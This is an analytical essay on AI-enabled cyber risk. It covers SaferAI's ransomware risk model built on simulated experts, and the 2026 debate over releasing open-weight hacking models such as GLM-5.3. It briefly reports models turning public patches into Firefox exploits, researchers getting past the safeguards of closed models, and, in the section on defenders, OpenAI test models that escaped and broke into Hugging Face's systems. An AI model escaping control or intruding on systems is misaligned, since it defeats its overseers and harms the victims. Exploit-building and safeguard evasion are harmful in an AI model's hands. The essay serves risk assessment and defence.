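
SaferAI published the simulated experts' values for two levels of AI ability. One represents the best AI of late 2025, and the other represents a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. The table uses the most likely value of each factor, and the last row gives their product.

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
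|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Loss per year | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

The chance of success rises most, by a factor of 1.7 with late-2025 AI and 2.2 with the stronger AI. This increase comes from small gains at several stages, none larger than about 30%. The number of attackers has the second-largest increase, and attempts per group hardly change with late-2025 AI.

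Using averages could change this ranking. The simulated experts' most likely value for getting into the network rose from 60% to 66% with late-2025 AI, but the low end of the range fell from 25% to 18%, so the average rose less or not at all. The high end for the number of groups rose from 40 to 58, which pulls the average up. Murray and colleagues used averages in their own analysis and found that no factor was the main driver in all nine scenarios, and that attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

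The full simulation gives a most likely loss of $103 million a year with late-2025 AI, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every task, the most likely loss is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The similarity between the $103 million and the $102 million without AI doesn't mean that AI made no difference, because the $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. Such a peak can be far below the product of the best guesses.

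### Human and simulated experts

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline value without it, and may have overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

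People whose estimates are far from everyone else's should usually be less sure of them. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts with outlying estimates gave wider ranges. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts, so some were probably much too confident.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in the ransomware scenario the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The table above may therefore understate what human specialists would expect.

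The simulated experts also made logical errors, sometimes giving a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, although it could by definition solve all the easier ones too. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts' explanation, that unreliable tools might slow skilled attackers down, may be right, but part of the drop came from how they stated their uncertainty.

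For quantities, the model uses a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that the baseline estimate for some quantity has a most likely value of 10, limits of 0 and 50, and an average of 15. A simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely value to 12, with limits of 8 and 16. The average falls to 12 even though the most likely value has risen. This happens only because the new range is narrower and more symmetrical.

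In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue that simulating experts with language models could make structured risk estimates affordable in many more cases, and that people can inspect and challenge the models' reasoning. SaferAI's comparison supports using simulated experts to estimate probabilities, but it covers only one scenario and gives little reason to trust their estimates of dollar losses.

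### Rare, very large losses

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread by itself to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. That equals the damage from more than 12,000 successful attacks in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, or almost a century of attacks at 128 a year.

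If such an event happens once every twenty years on average, it adds $500 million to the expected annual loss, five times as much as the scenario's ordinary attacks. But an analyst with ten years of records has a 60% chance of finding no such event, and would then underestimate the average annual loss by five-sixths. Having plenty of data on ordinary attacks doesn't prevent this error. One NotPetya every twenty years would add little to the total cost of cybercrime, which is hundreds of billions of dollars a year by some estimates. Rare events could still account for most of that total if much larger ones are possible.

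SaferAI's simulation can't produce a loss like NotPetya's, because its distribution for losses has a fixed maximum. The 90% range for recovery costs ends at $1.5 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that losses per attack probably have a heavy tail, and that modelling the tail separately would be better than expecting experts to allow for it. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

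NotPetya also doesn't fit the formula well, because a single release hit victims the attackers had never chosen. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is about programs that spread from machine to machine in this way.

### Outdated benchmarks, better defences and new methods

The column for late-2025 AI is already out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking ability of leading models doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies an almost sixfold increase in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The column for an AI that solves every task may now describe current models better. But the mapping has no higher level, so it cannot distinguish between two models that both solve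 every task.

Both benchmarks, like AISI's first network test, lack active defenders, so the experts had to guess how often an attack would set off an alarm. SaferAI plans to add evidence from simulated networks and incident reports.

The model also assumes that defences stay the same while attackers improve, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools faster. Because the model treats an attack as a chain of stages, halving the attackers' chance at just one stage through better defences would cut the overall chance with the strongest AI from 14% to 7%, close to the level without AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, tells AI companies to weigh their models' benefits to defenders as well. However, companies with 75 to 250 employees are among the least likely to install every security fix promptly.

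Attackers can also change their methods. The ransomware scenario includes only groups that get in by one route, which accounts for about 29% of ransomware attacks. If AI made another route easier and half of the ten groups switched to it, the scenario's estimated loss would halve even though all ten were still attacking. So adding up the nine scenarios doesn't give the total risk, and a lower estimate in one of them isn't evidence that companies are safer.

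A critic of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* thought that the reactions of criminals, companies and governments matter more than the details of each stage. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. The critic would rather ask experts to estimate the total loss directly, since they can take these reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that vague ones lead them to imagine different scenarios. It conceded that the fixed assumptions are probably the model's biggest drawback, and said it would like to try both approaches.

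The critic has a good argument about forecasting the total loss, but SaferAI's method is more useful for deciding which stage of an attack to defend. The human experts estimated that most of the increase in attackers' success with late-2025 AI came from gaining wider permissions on the victim's systems, which a single figure for the total loss would not have shown.

Incident data could show which approach forecasts better, but SaferAI had not yet compared its models with such data when it published the article. The comparison would also need narrower forecasts. With late-2025 AI, the top of the 90% range is about 200 times the bottom, so almost any plausible loss would fit the model.

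## The autumn 2026 test of predictions about open-weight hacking models

In April 2026, several commentators predicted what would happen if criminals got hold of a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. At the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to that level, so their predictions were tested that autumn. People soon disagreed about the result, partly because they were looking at different numbers.

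### From the April warnings to October

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and warned that other models would soon have similar abilities and that the fallout "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software, and predicted "chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) later collected these statements.

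Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought most of this language was exaggerated. But even in April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that the danger was less hypothetical than in earlier arguments over open models. On 28 April, Chmura (2026) made a narrower prediction in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that over the next months, attackers would more often exploit known flaws that users had not yet fixed.

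Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights two weeks later. According to Axios, the company had specifically trained the model to find software flaws, and it scored 84.5% on a test of that skill, higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder task of building working exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders could use it too.

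Lambert replied on 6 October with a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". It argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Lambert thought the release would have led to clearly more incidents, but that this would have been "an acceleration" and not "a step change in risk". The main evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

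Two weeks later, a run of severe flaws emerged that some people named "Black October". The worst were two in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. The PHP developers had planned to release a fix on 22 October, but word got out, so they released it a day early. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then, according to Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026). GitLab, which many companies use to store their code, had a flaw rated 10.0 that affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026).

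On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert gave more credit to the people who had soberly predicted a period of instability, and now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works.

The autumn test can't settle what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released in April. Selected defenders used it for almost five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and they found more than 10,000 flaws. Attackers who had Mythos Preview in April could have targeted software that still had those flaws. If GLM-5.3 does little harm, the delay may be one reason, which would support restricting Mythos. But if it does a lot of harm, that would count heavily against Lambert, since an April release would probably have been worse.

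### Four counts that moved differently

| Count | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August; over 100,000 in the year to 18 November |
| Flaws exploited | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August 2026 |
| Incidents reported | 43% of British businesses in the 2025 survey | Individual cases only |
| Harm done | $813 million in ransoms in 2024 | One suspected theft of billions of dollars |

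The first count covers flaws published in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list. The monthly figures are Google's, as reported in *Google* (Greig, 2026), and the yearly total comes from *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). FIRST, an association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for the whole year. The total passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. That implies at least 13,000 new flaws a month since then. Microsoft used to publish about 100 a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Talos, Cisco's security research unit.

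Most people who report a flaw want someone to fix it, so this count mainly reflects how hard defenders are looking for flaws. It also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one, which is why Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, considers it a misleading measure of risk.

Attackers exploited 141 different flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or 17.6 a month, up two thirds from 10.6 a month in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) also uses Google's data but puts the growth at almost 100%, perhaps because it compares different months. Additions to the list of exploited flaws kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA rose only 37% in a year when disclosures rose 105%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. If so,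 additions to CISA's list fell by about a third as a share of newly disclosed flaws.

Talos's explanation for the difference is that a criminal group with a few usable flaws can attack thousands of organisations, so it has little reason to collect more. Old flaws are often enough. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) found that more than a third of the flaws under active attack dated from 2025 or earlier. The number of exploited flaws therefore doesn't measure the number of attacks. CISA also adds a flaw to its list only once it has evidence of an attack, so it will add some flaws from October later.

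There is much less evidence for the other two counts. The British survey and the ransom total in the table predate GLM-5.3, so they are only baselines. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain in October. More break-ins could explain the strain, but so could the usual number of break-ins combined with a lot of emergency patching.

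The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals on 29 October amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. Even a $1 billion theft would exceed all the ransom payments that Chainalysis counted in 2024. But thieves have robbed crypto companies for years, and Lambert doubts that the industry is a good indicator of new dangers. Silcock describes site operators shutting down their servers because of the PHP flaws, a kind of harm that totals of ransoms and stolen money don't include.

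### Did attackers use open-weight models?

Defenders found the two PHP flaws with closed models. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google-owned Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon. A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws, but the PHP developers set it aside because they had bigger concerns and nobody could work out how to exploit it. Leaks may have helped the attackers who struck before the fix. The PHP Foundation complained that Calif had shown a video of the exploit and that another company had published fixes six hours early. It is unknown whether those attackers also used AI and, if so, which model.

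Other cases are just as ambiguous. Someone tried to break into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, through the October flaw. Alpine rebuilt the server and found that updating GitLab alone had not closed the hole (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026). In September, attackers exploited another GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). They could have moved that fast by using an AI model to work out the flaw from its fix, but in 2021 attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, within hours of its disclosure without any such model.

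Google's researchers think hackers are getting better at using AI to analyse fixes, and attribute the rise in exploitation more to known flaws than to newly discovered ones. Chmura's April prediction has therefore held up well so far. But Google's count ends in August, just as GLM-5.3's weights came out, so GLM-5.3 can't explain the rise. Earlier open-weight models and closed models may both have contributed.

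The best evidence about GLM-5.3 comes from an experiment by Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, published on 30 October as *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They tested whether the model could exploit the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published in a program's source code and when it reaches users' computers. They gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have let a malicious web page steal files from anyone who visited it. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

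Those attacks would have been harder for a real beginner than the $1,000 suggests. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. In other tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

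GLM-5.3 can do real damage in a test, but Blanco, citing Lambert, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it by 6 October. How much the lack of attributions means depends on how often investigators can identify the model, which is hard when attackers run it on their own machines and leave no records with a provider. If investigators could identify it in 5% of cases, 20 serious attacks would still have a 36% chance of producing no attribution (0.95^20).

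### Testing for a change in rate

A count of incidents can reveal a change even when nobody knows which model the attackers used. Suppose that 10 incidents a month are normal. If they are independent, the chance of exactly k in a month is

e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

Adding this up for every k from 0 to 15 gives 95.1%, so 16 or more would occur by chance in about 5% of months. A month with 16 is therefore some evidence that the rate has risen, but a month with 13 is hardly any evidence of that.

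Someone who checks every month for a year, though, has a 45% chance of seeing at least one month of 16 or more even if the true rate stays at 10. The test can also miss a real change. If the true rate rises to 15 a month, a single month has only a 43% chance of reaching 16. Counting three months together makes that rise easier to detect. The normal total would be 30, and a total of 40 or more would occur by chance a little under 5% of the time. At the higher rate, it would occur 79% of the time.

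Incidents are often not independent, because many attackers use the same flaw at once. Suppose the usual 10 incidents a month come from an average of two flaws, each of which leads to five break-ins. Sixteen or more incidents then require at least four flaws, which happens by chance in 14% of months. A flaw like the ones in PHP could cause a spike that is only weak evidence of a change in the underlying rate.

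The exploited flaws are a real example, with a baseline close to 10 a month. At the 2025 rate, there would have been about 85 in eight months, and Google counted 141. Allowing for chance in both years, the rate was between 1.3 and 2.1 times as high as in 2025. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the increase, unless a few groups of attackers account for most of the flaws. But the calculation can't distinguish more exploitation from better detection.

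Delays are a bigger problem for a test of GLM-5.3. Criminals need time to set up a new model, and victims may not notice a break-in for months. In the next table, attackers spend September preparing, then carry out twice as many attacks per month starting in October. A quarter of attacks are discovered in the same month, a quarter one month later, and half two months later.

| Month | Attacks | Expected reports | Chance of 16 or more reports |
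|---|---|---|---|
| September | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| October | 20 | 12.5 | 19% |
| November | 20 | 15 | 43% |
| December | 20 | 20 | 84% |

If these invented but not unreasonable assumptions held, someone looking for a change on 6 October, as Lambert did, would have found none, even though attacks were about to double. Lambert's observation was good evidence against an immediate catastrophe but weak evidence against anything slower.

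Better reporting causes the opposite error, because the count can rise even if the number of attacks stays the same. Many companies probably searched their systems more carefully after the scare over PHP.

Two precautions would help. Analysts can count each incident in the month of the attack, not the month of the report, and treat the latest months' counts as provisional until late reports arrive. They can also compare attacks that models like GLM-5.3 should make easier, such as those that exploit recently fixed flaws, with attacks that the models should hardly affect, such as break-ins with passwords stolen long ago. Better reporting would probably raise the counts of both kinds, while a new hacking model should mostly raise the count of the first.

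Lambert and the April warnings both predict more incidents, so even a perfect count would not decide between them. They disagree about how many more there will be and how bad they will be. A rise from 10 to 15 a month would fit the acceleration Lambert predicts, while a rise to 100 a month, with hospitals and banks out of action, would fit Wiblin's disaster scenario. Lambert called the other side's forecast falsifiable, but "substantial" harm that would be "crippling" to infrastructure sets no numerical threshold. In the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) raised the question of what would change the hosts' minds. A useful answer would specify a size of loss and a date.

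The date matters because Moonshot published the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so any rise in attacks from December onwards could be due to either model.

### Withholding dangerous abilities

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. Attackers such as ransomware groups can change their tactics in a week, faster than victims such as hospitals can adapt. Even if defenders eventually fix every flaw that an open-weight model can find, criminals can attack slow organisations until then. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who waits for proof of harm will get it too late to act on it.

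Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds criminals back. An AI agent that helps with many tasks at once and runs privately, where no provider can watch, could therefore change their business more than a better tool for finding flaws. Epoch AI's experiment also supports this side. Its researchers called the work a security exercise but otherwise behaved like attackers, and no provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, refused or stopped them.

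Closed models are not secure either. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their developers can at least fix those safeguards. The proposal's greater weakness is that it needs nearly every capable developer to agree. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, the delay would have lasted about two months, until the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

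If Papadatos is right, losses should rise first among hospitals, small companies and other organizations that are slow to update their software, and keep rising after the surge in disclosures subsides. Investigators should also begin to trace serious attacks to open-weight models.

### Giving defenders the same tools

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped test models broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls that overstated. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and people who write free software should have advanced tools too, and that a few companies should not control them. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe warns that restrictions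 also hurt start-ups and independent researchers who build defences. Saxe sees no contradiction between this and calling GLM-5.2 an emergency. The two views can both hold, since criminals with private AI are a reason to equip defenders quickly.

This argument is strongest when the supply of flaws is limited. A defender who finds a flaw can fix it for every user, and attackers then can't use it against up-to-date targets. Talos expects the surge to level off for this reason. AI models have been finding known kinds of flaws in old code, and developers can check new code before they release it. After researchers recognised format string flaws as a new kind of flaw in 2000, discoveries of them rose until 2005 and then declined.

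But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it can reveal the flaw to everyone else. Most of the evidence that AI helps defenders also comes from closed models, including the 10,000 flaws found with Mythos Preview and the two in PHP. That evidence supports giving strong models to defenders, but not necessarily to everybody. The case for open weights depends on the defenders whom the closed programmes leave out, and Hugging Face's experience is only one example.

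Lambert describes open-weight models as "providing balance" between attack and defence and expects a turbulent, costly period that people will muddle through. Talos's forecast is easier to check because it will be wrong if disclosures are still climbing in a few years. That would mean the supply of flaws was larger than Talos thought, or that AI-written code is adding new ones.

### Using the lag to prepare

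A third group thinks the argument over release has little effect on the outcome. In April 2025, a year before Mythos, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. She proposed making the most of "adaptation buffers" as a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains the buffer as the time society has to adapt after someone first demonstrates an ability, usually at high cost. The buffer runs out as the price falls and other developers catch up.

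By June, Uren (2026) thought that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to get ready. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these hacking abilities from malicious users.

On this view, the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were a buffer, and what matters is how well people used it. Defenders found thousands of flaws, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Yet GLM-5.3 broke into every Firefox version Epoch AI tried, and the PHP flaw that auditors noted in 2024 was still there in October 2026. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, moving fixes out of test versions faster, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker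 could combine the flaws they reveal.

Toner disagrees with SaferAI less here than the slogans suggest. Toner objects to relying on restriction to last. Barry estimates the buffer for hacking at six to seven months. Z.ai's two-week delay added little to that, but a six-month delay would have roughly doubled it.

People who hold this view expect each new ability to become widely available within months, whatever the leading companies decide. The harm should then depend on how quickly organisations install fixes. Epoch AI's researchers expect the patch gap to get more dangerous and to extend to closed-source programs, because models are learning to recover readable code from compiled software.

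### Countries without their own models

Restriction also looks different from outside the United States and China. In the *Indian Express* on 29 April, Prakash (2026) argued that if India protects its critical systems with American closed models, a change in American foreign policy could take that protection away, which Prakash considers an unacceptable risk. China may be a threat too, but once a developer has published a model under an open licence, Indians can modify it and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't switch it off.

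Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such a concentration the clearest argument for open models.

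A provider could address part of this by giving foreign defenders the same access as American ones, but that would help only while relations were good, and Prakash doesn't want to depend on that. An objection that is harder to answer is that criminals can use an open-weight model to attack India as easily as Indians can use it for defence. A country with few security specialists may be slow to install fixes, and would then be harmed more by the attacks than helped by the tools.

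Prakash's argument implies that a government or company will eventually cut a country off from a closed model it relies on for security. It also implies that countries without their own leading models will build their defences on open-weight ones, including Chinese ones, if they can. Those countries would then have a strong interest in opposing any international agreement to keep such models closed.
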